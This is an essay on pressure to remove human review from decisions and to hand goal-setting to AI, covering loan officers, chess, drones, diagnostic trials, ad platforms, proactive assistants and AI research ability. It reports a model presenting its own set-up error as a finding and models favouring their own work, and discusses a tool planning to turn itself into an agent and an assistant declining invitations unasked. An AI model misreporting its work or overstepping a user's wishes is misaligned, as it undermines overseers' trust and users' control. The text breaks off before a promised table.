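In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools for an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason is that people are slow, expensive and error-prone, so a process runs better without them. The technical reason is that a system that chooses its own actions also learns and reasons better. Someone could accept either reason and reject the other.

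The economic half of the argument begins with users, who have a reason to let software take the remaining steps when a tool's answer is only a step towards the result they want. A driver wants directions only in order to arrive. An investor who gets an excellent stock tip still has to buy before the price moves, and would prefer a program that makes the money. A company that keeps a person in the process may then lose to a competitor that doesn't. Branwen accepts that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change, but thinks "the pressure will always be there."

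On the technical side, a system learning to pick things up with a robot arm would learn almost nothing from just studying a large collection of random arm movements, because the collection would probably contain no successful grips. If the system controls the arm, it can try its best guess, see what goes wrong and try a better one. Branwen's other example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and reached positions that had never appeared in human games.

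Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to answer. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also covers only performance and not safety, since a tool that can only answer is safer than an agent that can choose to act.

The technical half of Branwen's argument is weaker than it looks because it counts very different things as actions. Many of the examples take place inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine or how long to work on a hard question. AlphaGo's games against itself were also simulated. A system can do all of that and still only display its answer, as Karnofsky's tool does. It needs to act in the world only to get data it can't get any other way, such as the results of a drug trial. Even then, it could propose the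 trial and wait for people to approve it. The objection to waiting is that it takes time and money, so much of the technical argument depends on the economic one. Branwen's reading list includes an opposing view from Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency.

*Tools want to become agents*, a post on a discussion forum, reaches a similar conclusion. If someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to achieve a goal using whatever resources its owner has, the most powerful of those resources may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent with that goal. One reader objected that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would not create an agent that carries on. Another replied that a tool can stop as soon as it has suggested a plan, and the plan can still be to build an agent.

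Nothing like this happened with decision support systems, which could not represent themselves as a resource. A reader of the same post raised a more ordinary worry, that people will gradually make a tool more like an agent because "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". That worry fits the history of business software much better.

### How review limits speed

Branwen's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If human review takes a fraction r of the time for a decision, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most

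1/r

times as fast. When review takes half the time, the most anyone can gain is a doubling.

Suppose software and clerks take five minutes to collect and score a loan applicant's details, and a loan officer then takes five minutes to review the result. If the lender makes the first step instant, the decision still takes five minutes, and faster computers can't shorten it further.

In the same example, the pressure on the officer grows as the software improves. At the start, removing her review would have cut the total time from ten minutes to five, making the process twice as fast. Once the software's part takes only half a minute, removing the review would cut the total from five and a half minutes to half a minute, making the process eleven times as fast. The lender now has a much bigger incentive to do without the officer, even though she works as quickly and judges as well as before.

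How much this matters depends on whether a single decision has to be quick. A lender with a queue of applications can avoid delays by paying for more officers. More staff would not help in high-frequency trading, where firms compete to act within a tiny fraction of a second. Branwen thinks this partly explains what happened to Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost it more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. A firm in that business could not stay profitable with many people in its process, so when the software failed, it was hard for anyone to understand the problem and intervene in time.

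### When review improves accuracy

Slow review is still worth paying for if it makes decisions better. It improves accuracy when people correct more of the tool's errors than they introduce. Let a be the probability that the tool is right, d the share of its errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. Accuracy after review is then

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

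The first part is the right answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second is the wrong ones that she puts right. Review helps if the errors she corrects, (1 − a)d, outnumber the right answers she spoils, af. Rearranging this gives the condition

a < d/(d + f)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer corrects half of a tool's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers. The limit is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91. This is what she does to 1,000 cases from a tool below the limit and from one above it:

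| | Tool right 80% of the time | Tool right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she corrects | 100 | 25 |
| Right answers she spoils | 40 | about 48 |
| Accuracy after review | 86% | about 93% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the better tool gives her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake. If she overruled only 1% of right answers, the limit would rise to about 0.98, so a reviewer who rarely overrules right answers can improve even a very good tool. A reviewer who approves everything has a d and an f of zero. Her review leaves accuracy unchanged, but the organisation still pays for it and waits longer for each decision.

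The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. In the second column, the reviewer corrects 25 errors and creates about 48. If one of the 25 would have killed a patient and each of the 48 causes an unnecessary blood test, the hospital should keep the reviewer. Rare disasters are also hard to include in an estimate of d, because a trial with a few hundred cases may not contain one.

It also assumes that everyone agrees on the right answer. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed an AI's advice on managing patients and often selected only some of its recommendations. A language model can easily list every test in the textbook, but doctors have limited time and have to ration low-value tests and spread others over several visits. A scoring scheme that rewards complete lists would count some of those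 omissions as errors, just as scoring by reoffending would count against the Virginia judges who were lenient with young defendants.

### Chess, consumer credit and drones

In advanced chess, each player may use a chess program during the game. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. By the late 1990s and early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to programs, but still won games by choosing well among the moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including slips of the mouse, that a program could exploit. The human contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

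The review formula fits this history well. As the programs improved, a rose, and players found fewer errors to correct in the moves that remained doubtful, so d fell. Players still sometimes clicked on the wrong square, so f stayed above zero. A player who corrects 1% of a program's errors and spoils 1% of its good moves helps only if the program is right less than half the time. Branwen gives no tournament statistics for the turning point, so the date is rough.

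Chess is unusually well suited to automation because everyone agrees what counts as winning, each game gives a clear result and nobody dies if the program fails. Yet ordinary chess tournaments ban computer help, even though it would improve the moves, because players and spectators want a contest between people.

Lenders automated many consumer credit decisions because human review was expensive. American loan officers once relied largely on their own impression of an applicant and his record. In the late 1950s, Fair, Isaac and Company began selling lenders scorecards that added up points for facts such as how long an applicant had held a job. A loan officer could treat the total as advice. Lenders later set cut-off scores and had computers approve applicants well above the cut-off and refuse those well below it. People handled the borderline and unusual cases.

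Credit cards made this attractive because they brought in huge numbers of applications for small amounts. Suppose a review costs a card company $5 and a customer who fails to repay costs it $1,000. Reviews then pay for themselves only if they prevent, on balance, at least one bad account in every 200 applications. An officer could judge applicants better than the scorecard and still not save the company enough to cover her wages. A mortgage involves far more money, so the same calculation can justify having a person review it.

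A lender also has trouble finding out how good its officers are. If an officer approves an applicant whom the score would have refused, the lender learns whether he repays, but if she refuses one whom the score would have approved, it never learns whether he would have repaid. The law didn't protect officers' jobs either. US rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 explicitly recognised statistically sound scoring systems, and a lender accused of discrimination can probably defend a formula more easily than an officer's impressions.

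In military targeting, the main pressure to automate comes from the pace of operations. Branwen describes a US drone programme that grew faster than the Air Force could hire and keep pilots to oversee it, with signs that operational pressure was leading the remaining overseers to approve decisions without real scrutiny. By 2019, after years of official promises to keep a person in the decision, the Pentagon had begun to discuss in its papers autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. Branwen relies mostly on press reports, which indicate a trend but don't measure how careful the reviews were.

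Reviews can get shorter without anyone ordering it. Suppose ten analysts each take 20 minutes to check a proposed target, so together they check 30 an hour. If new software proposes 300 an hour and the analysts must check them all, they have two minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm that the coordinates match the building, but not to find out whether a family has moved in. The commander could keep the 20-minute check and ignore nine proposals out of ten, but this would be hard to defend during a war if the enemy seemed to be moving faster.

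The analysts would still approve every strike, so an official could truthfully say that people made the decisions. High average accuracy would be a particularly poor reason to remove the analysts, because one mistake may kill many people and whether a target is legitimate can be in dispute.

### Doctors with and without AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its output, as is standard in decision support.

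The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. One of the experiments they discuss used the same setup for several tasks:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

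The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy must have been below the review limit for birds and above it for hotel reviews. The limit therefore depends on the reviewer as well as the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject are better at judging when to overrule the AI.

In the best-known medical example, from late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors up to six cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). The cases were apparently drawn from the same 105 that Berner and colleagues used to test QMR and its competitors in 1994. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

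Doctors may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the trial tested none of these explanations. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) then had 70 doctors work with GPT-4 in a different way. A staff member showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into a version of the model, so they could not describe it badly. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, then the model compared the two assessments and commented on the differences.

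Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The model alone scored 87% in one part of the paper and 90% in another, which was not significantly better than the doctors using it. A better way of working therefore seems to close much of the gap with the model, but the trial changed several things at once and didn't show that doctors add anything to the model's diagnosis.

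With stronger models, the gap between AI alone and doctors using AI can be large. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a trial with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) counted how often a doctor's first three diagnoses included the correct one. The figure was 37.2% without AI, 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Only one of 69 correct answers became wrong after a doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. The main problem was that doctors often ignored good advice. They corrected their answer in only 85 of the 178 cases where they started out wrong and GPT-5 was right.

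Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report enough detail to work out a, d and f for real doctors. They had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and textbooks and cites its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their 736 decisions give these values:

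- CORA was right in 644 decisions, so a is 0.875.
- When CORA was wrong, physicians still ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, so d is about 0.34.
- When CORA was right, physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644 decisions, so f is about 0.10.

The limit is therefore about 0.76, and CORA was well above it. CORA helped the physicians, but their review made the final answers about five percentage points less accurate than CORA's own.

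In 61 of the 67 spoiled cases, the physician had been wrong from the start and did not accept CORA's correct answer. All 31 errors that physicians avoided were on questions they had already answered correctly. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA both began with a wrong answer, no physician ended with the right one. These physicians caught an error only if they already knew the answer, so any deskilling would reduce the value of their review.

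CORA's sources didn't reliably help physicians check its answers. When physicians had the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions if none of the sources seemed to support CORA. If at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which sources looked convincing. But a source can easily be about the right disease without supporting the answer, and a busy doctor may not notice.

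In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The new analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the old one. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but still did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results because most researchers don't test the AI alone.

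Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes one such division, proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard. In a study of 227 radiologists, his team found that AI help brought no improvement on average, because the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. He suggests that AI should read the scans it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This could well produce better results than having a doctor review every scan, but it automates the decisions on scans the AI is confident about.

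### The case for removing the doctor, and the replies

In the August 2026 *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors argue that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors who use AI. Medical Economics quotes their view that people who try to correct the AI's errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". This follows from the review formula once a tool is above the limit, but it is much harder to know whether AI is above it in ordinary care.

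Most of the trials used written cases that a clinician had already tidied up. Goh and colleagues warn against treating their result as support for diagnosis without doctors, because their trial did not test skills such as interviewing a patient. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. But many of the models in those studies were much weaker than today's, and newer systems do more than answer written cases. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that Microsoft's diagnostic AI works through a patient's case step by step and was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

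Robert Wachter, a physician and author, objects to the essay on different grounds. He agrees that AI will eventually learn to interpret messy real cases, which many of his colleagues had thought only people could do. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he says that the essay neglects what doctors offer besides diagnosis and choice of treatment, and that patients will probably keep valuing it. If he is right, comparing diagnostic scores leaves out part of what patients come for.

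Institutions can also keep a doctor in the process regardless of the scores. The medical information service epocrates points out that reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability rules are written for care supervised by a person. A hospital that switched to AI alone might not get paid, and would not know who was responsible when something went wrong.

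Doctors also defend their position. The head of the American Medical Association said in August that "physicians have to be in the loop" (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). In October the association and five specialty societies objected to claims that AI is better informed than doctors (Littrell, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, 2026). Doctors have an obvious interest in making this argument, as a venture capitalist does in making the opposite one, but their influence can delay automation even where their evidence is weak.

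### Decisions that stayed with people

Some decision aids have remained advisory for decades. Computers have interpreted electrocardiograms since the 1960s, and the machines commonly mark their interpretations as unconfirmed until a doctor has reviewed them. The review is easy to justify because it takes only a minute or two and a missed heart attack can kill. In the United States, insurers also pay doctors for it. But doctors don't always check carefully, and they have left some of the machines' false reports of atrial fibrillation uncorrected.

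Virginia's risk scores for sentencing, advisory since 2002, are a better example because judges clearly used their authority to depart from them. Only a judge can impose a sentence, so the state could not have automated the decision just by buying better software. Automation would also have saved little time, since a judge has to hear the case anyway. In consumer credit, by contrast, the review was a separate step that a lender could remove without changing anything else.

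These examples show that pressure to automate can fail to produce automation for a long time when a mistake is serious, review adds little delay, and the law names the person who decides, even if that person is no more accurate than the tool. This is consistent with Branwen's argument, which allowed for legal barriers and described only a constant pressure.

Ginzberg and Stohr's 1982 definition left a decision to people when automating it was impossible or undesirable. For chess players and loan officers, the reason was mostly that automation was impossible, and that reason disappeared as the software improved. For the Virginia judges, automation was undesirable, because a more accurate forecast of reoffending would not have settled how much leniency a 20-year-old deserves. Both reasons apply in part to doctors, since a patient wants a correct diagnosis but may also have to choose between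 a longer life and a more comfortable one. If hospitals keep doctors in charge of diagnosis only because machines are not yet good enough, the trials of 2026 suggest that this reason may not last much longer.

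## Is the choice of goals itself being handed to AI?

A lender that automates its credit decisions still decides how many bad loans it will accept. A hospital that let AI diagnose patients without a doctor would still have chosen diagnosis as the AI's job. In both cases people hand over decisions but still set the goals. But choosing goals takes time and money, and people often do it badly, so Branwen's argument about slow and expensive humans applies to goal-setting too. Some companies already sell products that take over part of goal-setting.

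How much a person gives up depends on what she leaves to the AI. Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop uses AI for her advertising:

| | What the AI would decide | How far this has gone by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | When and where to place the ads she has written | Routine in advertising, and spreading through office work |
| Query | Which customers to look for, and which ad to try next | Routine in advertising, and growing in research |
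| Objective | Whether to aim for clicks, sales or profit | Partial; people often pick from a supplier's list or accept a default |
| Purpose | Whether the shop should grow or stay small enough to run alone | People rarely hand this over openly, but it can drift |

She can let software choose the customers and still decide what the shop is for. But if she accepts a default and nobody mentions the alternatives, she can lose control of the objective without deciding to.

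### From keywords to a budget and a result

In the early 2000s, an advertiser on Google's search engine chose the keywords that triggered her ad and the most she would pay for a click. Google later offered automated bidding, which lets her set a target such as $40 per sale and have the software choose a bid for each search. With Performance Max, which Google opened to all advertisers in 2021, she supplies a budget, the result she wants, and some text and pictures. The software decides what to bid, who sees the ads, and whether the ads appear in search results, on YouTube or in Gmail. She can describe the customers she wants, but Google treats the description as a hint and may show the ads to other people.

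Meta made similar changes on Facebook and Instagram under the name Advantage+. Advertisers can still set firm limits on location and minimum age, but Meta treats many of their other audience preferences as suggestions. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter Stratechery, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he eventually wanted businesses to state their objective and connect their bank account, leaving Meta to make the ads, find the customers and measure the results.

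Advertisers had good reasons to accept this. The software can adjust its bid for every search using information about the searcher that the advertiser never sees, and a small shop has no specialist to choose keywords.

The advertiser still has to choose the result that the software pursues. Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop has $10,000 to spend and asks for as many test-ride bookings as possible. The software finds people who like free outings, and their bookings cost $20 each in advertising. The shop gets 500 test rides, but only 2% of these people buy, so it sells 10 bicycles. Bookings from commuters would have cost $50 each, so the shop would have had only 200 test rides, but if 10% of the commuters bought, it would have sold 20 bicycles. The owner can fix this by sending her sales figures to the platform and asking for sales instead. She may then discover that she also cares about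 customers who come back for repairs, or about having Sundays off, which are harder to include in a sales report.

Many advertisers complained that they could neither see nor steer what Performance Max was doing, and Google gave some control back. It let them exclude searches for particular brands, including their own. In 2025 it let them list negative keywords, which are searches that should never trigger an ad, and began to report results separately for each channel, such as YouTube. Excluding their own brand is useful because someone who searches for it was probably going to buy from them anyway, so an ad on that search looks very successful but may add hardly any sales.

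These controls mostly let an advertiser forbid things and see what happened. The software still finds the customers, although Google also kept its ordinary search campaigns for people who want to choose keywords. The platforms sell the advertising space that their software buys for her, so an advertiser who no longer chooses her customers relies partly on the seller's figures to judge whether she got a good deal.

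### Assistants that act before anyone asks

An advertiser at least has to name a result, but some personal assistants, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, now start tasks that nobody has requested. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month in December 2026. The user connects her accounts and perhaps states a few preferences, and the assistant has to infer what else she wants from sources such as her messages, calendar and past purchases.

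One way to limit this is for the AI to leave important decisions to the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's description of one of its models, the model fills routine gaps from context and goes ahead on sensible assumptions if the user doesn't reply, but waits for the user's answer on consequential decisions. A good human secretary does roughly the same. But which decisions are consequential depends on the user's purposes, which the model may not know.

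Suppose a user has turned down a friend's last three monthly dinner invitations because of work. An assistant could reasonably infer that she will decline the fourth, and send a polite refusal. No single refusal matters much, but a year of them may end the friendship, which she would have called very consequential if asked. The assistant has also mistaken what she did under pressure for what she wants, which is easy to do whenever AI infers objectives from behaviour.

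An assistant that speaks up unprompted could also help her set her own goals, much as a reminder might have led Ackoff's managers to review their old make-or-buy decisions. If it reminded her that she had last seen this friend in March and asked whether she wanted to go, it would raise a question she had stopped asking and leave the answer to her. This would require about the same inference from her calendar as sending the refusal, but sending the refusal is more convenient.

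*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies to AI what economists and lawyers know about people who act on behalf of others. Such people usually know things their employers don't, have some discretion, and may not be loyal. Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The objective is clear, but the user hasn't said which platforms are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may pass work on to other agents. Employers handle such gaps with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt thinks these might not be effective for AI agents, which work at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret.

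So people who hand over only the execution of a broad goal also hand over the choice of many smaller goals. The user in Kolt's example chose only a number and a deadline, so the agent would have to choose the product, the customers and how honest to be with them.

### Research, where choosing the question is the skilled part

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run its own code, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Several of its other answers had seemed wrong, but in each case the expert's own solution contained a mistake.

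However, the experts had already chosen the questions. Many of them took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of the conditions so that the answer would be new. Chandra and colleagues explain that such a calculation comes late in the work, after physicists have constructed a theory, decided what to ask of it, and turned that question into something they can calculate. The one problem that Astra missed went in the opposite direction. Astra was given a curve and had to find an equation that would produce it, which required reading the terms of the question a little loosely. A single failure proves very little, but a researcher with imprecise data often has to do the same.

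Chandra and colleagues report that when physicists ask agents to suggest new problems, the agents dwell on details a person would consider uninteresting. They also find agents poor at changing direction, whereas a good researcher who is stuck looks for a simpler problem that is just as interesting. They base these impressions on experience and conversations, and say they can't quantify them.

The research group Epoch AI has measured something similar by giving models the work its own staff do and marking the results by the same standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much the models it was testing could write, so 22% of the runs returned no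 answer, and it presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The 22% figure was presumably correct, but it reflected a mistake in the set-up. A competent researcher would have raised the limit and rerun the experiment.

Newer models still have this problem. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard and that they struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a system that might one day choose its own goals.

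AI is much better at choosing experiments once somebody has set the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting the data to train a language model on. Models and 24 human experts decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent ran them so that programming skill would not affect the result. The study compared how much computing time they needed to reach a given score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so if the expert needed 23 hours of computing time, the model would need about 10. Its runs cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for the experts'. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

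Each task came with a clear score to maximise, which real research often lacks. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring method in four of the tasks and tested two older models again. The models had to invent their own measures of progress, and their efficiency fell to 49% and 40% of its previous level. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the human experts never tried this harder version, so their efficiency might have fallen as much. The measures that the weaker model invented often predicted the real score poorly.

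The same study gives reason not to assume that people supply the originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either. The experts were better than the models at judging results, however. The strongest of them first measured how much a score varied between runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

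Choosing between whole projects is harder to test because nobody can wait to see how they all turn out. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs each result is uncertain by about ten points, so most of the models may have done no better than guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

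This standard has its own weakness, because experts often disagree about which research is worth doing. Before any discussion, they agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Baig and colleagues raised agreement by having the experts discuss the proposals and by keeping only confident judgements with a clear gap between the two scores. The 77% therefore applies to the easier choices. One reader of the version of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong thought neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

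It would be convenient if AI were good at carrying out research and bad only at choosing directions, because people would then have an obvious role. *IdeaTaste* (2026) makes this less likely. Its AI agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote research proposals, more than 90,000 in all, which the researchers compared with the papers that people in the field published in 2026. The proposals fell well short. But the main trouble was in turning a direction into a concrete approach, more than in finding the directions that the field went on to take. Hong and colleagues noticed the same thing at Epoch, where models suggested promising directions but struggled to design experiments that anyone could act on. And when Epoch asked models to discover a better way to train AI, their best attempts achieved at most 15% of the improvement from a recent human invention, according to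 Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

Predicting where a field will go still differs from deciding where it should go. A model that has read last year's papers can probably guess which subjects will be popular next year. If most researchers used it to pick their topics, they would be following a forecast of their own behaviour, and neglected subjects would stay neglected. Agents might eventually find good subjects that people have overlooked, but *IdeaTaste* shows little sign of this. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas matched no human paper.

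Mathematicians have had to think about this question sooner than most people because AI has solved some of their most famous open problems. Chandra and colleagues note that in some cases the people who prompted the AI agents had no formal mathematical expertise. They didn't need to know which questions were worth asking if mathematicians had already chosen them.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but argues that this objective is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. It used to be a fairly good proxy, because a person usually had to understand a subject deeply to settle a hard question in it. An AI can now produce a correct proof before any person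 understands why the result is true. Mathematicians can still study the proof and learn from it, but a company can announce a solved problem without waiting for that.

### Better choices and the ability to change course

There is a strong case for letting AI set more of the goals, and part of it comes from the record of decision support. People leave important facts out of their questions and choose objectives that miss what they care about. An AI that relied less on their instructions might serve them better. It would also be cheaper, judging by the costs in *TasteVal*. And users often don't choose an objective themselves. If a driver has never changed her route planner's default, an AI that knows her child gets carsick would probably choose a better objective for her.

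Many people would also rather not choose. A father of three small children may be happy never to compare electricity tariffs again, and this would hardly mean he had lost control of his life, since he has more time for the things he wants to control.

The objection is about what happens when he wants something different. Chin and colleagues count being able to reset one's goals as part of control, and he can easily do that with electricity by reading the bill and switching supplier. Larger aims are harder to reset. A person has to notice that the present aim isn't working, think of another and still be able to act on it, and delegation can interfere with each step. The user whose assistant refuses her dinner invitations no longer has to write to her friend each month, so she may not notice how long it has been since they met. The bicycle shop that has let a platform find its customers for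 ten years may not know who they are, and if the owner leaves, much of what the software has learned stays with the platform.

Physics may have a slower version of the problem. Chandra and colleagues say that calculations like theirs used to make good first projects for new researchers, who could learn the techniques and get an original result. Now an agent can produce the result for a few dollars, so they think such a calculation is suitable only as an exercise. Physicists presumably learn what makes a question interesting partly by working through many that turn out not to be. If students stop doing so, the field could gradually lose the judgement it now relies on people to supply. This is speculation, and testing it would take a generation.

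### Why skill doesn't settle who decides

AI's weaknesses in choosing research may not last. If its efficiency at experiments keeps doubling every three months, its judgement of projects could improve quickly too. Even if an AI chose better projects than any committee within a few years, whether it should also choose the aims would still be a separate question.

But each of the tests above measured AI against a standard that people had already set, such as a correct answer, a score or the preferences of experts. Opus 5.5, for example, was 2.3 times as efficient only at raising a particular score. To show in the same way that an AI chooses better ends, researchers would first need a standard for good ends that people agree on. Where people disagree about ends, more tests of this kind can't settle the disagreement.

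Similarly, a financial adviser may know far more than her client about markets, tax and life expectancy. She can tell him that if he retires at 60, he will have to sell the house at 80. But she doesn't know better than he does whether five more years with his grandchildren are worth the house, and better forecasts would not change that.

This argument supports leaving only some choices of goals to people, because most of what people call goals are means to something else. A physicist wants to solve a problem because she thinks the answer will help explain black holes. If an AI had a much better record of finding useful problems, she would have good reason to let it choose. The same reasoning could justify letting an AI set a laboratory's whole research programme. It would not settle how much a government should spend on black hole research and how much on cancer research, since people who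 agree on all the facts can still disagree about that.

An AI might also come to know better than a person does what would make her happy, as close friends sometimes do. A friend who is certain that she hates her job has a reason to tell her so, but no right to resign for her.

The legal rules that Kolt draws on reflect the same view. One person becomes another's agent when the two agree that he will act for her and subject to her control. She may have chosen him for his talent, but his authority comes from the agreement, which she can normally end. People can hand very large choices to an AI on the same basis. But the agreement means much less if ending it is impractical. The bicycle shop's owner would have to start again without knowing her own customers, so she may never seriously consider ending it.

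## Which arrangements have helped people stay in charge?

The owner of the bicycle shop can end her arrangement with the platform whenever she likes, but she needs a way to tell when she should. Researchers, designers and lawmakers have tried to help people in her position, mostly by making a tool's mistakes easier to notice. These remedies usually take extra time, and some reduce accuracy. Far fewer remedies help people decide what they want the tool to do.

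### Criticising the doctor's plan

Several remedies have the person form a view before the computer offers one. Perry Miller, an anaesthetist at Yale, built an early example called ATTENDING, in which an anaesthetist proposed a plan for a patient and the program criticised it. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) contrasted this with programs that imitate a doctor's decision-making and so end up "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine".

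Suppose a patient with a weak heart needs an emergency operation soon after a meal. If the anaesthetist puts him to sleep and inserts a breathing tube very quickly, he is less likely to inhale vomit, but sudden changes in blood pressure may strain his heart. A program that issues its own plan has to settle that trade-off itself, whereas a program that critiques the anaesthetist's plan can point out that the plan protects his lungs at some risk to his heart, mention a gentler method, and leave the choice to her. Miller thought that identifying and discussing such trade-offs was central to his critiquing approach.

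The designers of TraumAID, a program for treating severe injuries, came to the same idea after building an expert system that planned the treatment itself. They then had to get doctors to take notice of its plans, but in an early pilot, doctors disliked having the whole plan constantly on display. According to *Critiquing*, a report on the project, the designers next proposed that doctors tell the program what they intended to do and that the program respond to that. QMR's critique function worked in a similar way.

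A doctor who uses such a program reads only comments on her own plan. But she has to state the plan first, which takes time that a trauma team may not have. She may also get little help if she has misunderstood the whole case, because the program starts from her idea of it.

There is less evidence for critiquing than its age would suggest. ATTENDING, a critiquing program, was an experimental aid for teaching anaesthesia residents. In 1999 Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues found that laboratory staff identifying antibodies in blood made fewer errors when a program criticised their steps. That supports critiquing over no help, but it doesn't show that a critique works better than a ready-made answer.

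### Deciding before seeing the advice

A simpler method is to hold back the tool's answer until the user has had a chance to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

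Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three designs that were meant to make them think first:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to answer alone, and could then see the suggestion and change their answer.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

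The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row follows approximately from the other two and isn't in the paper.

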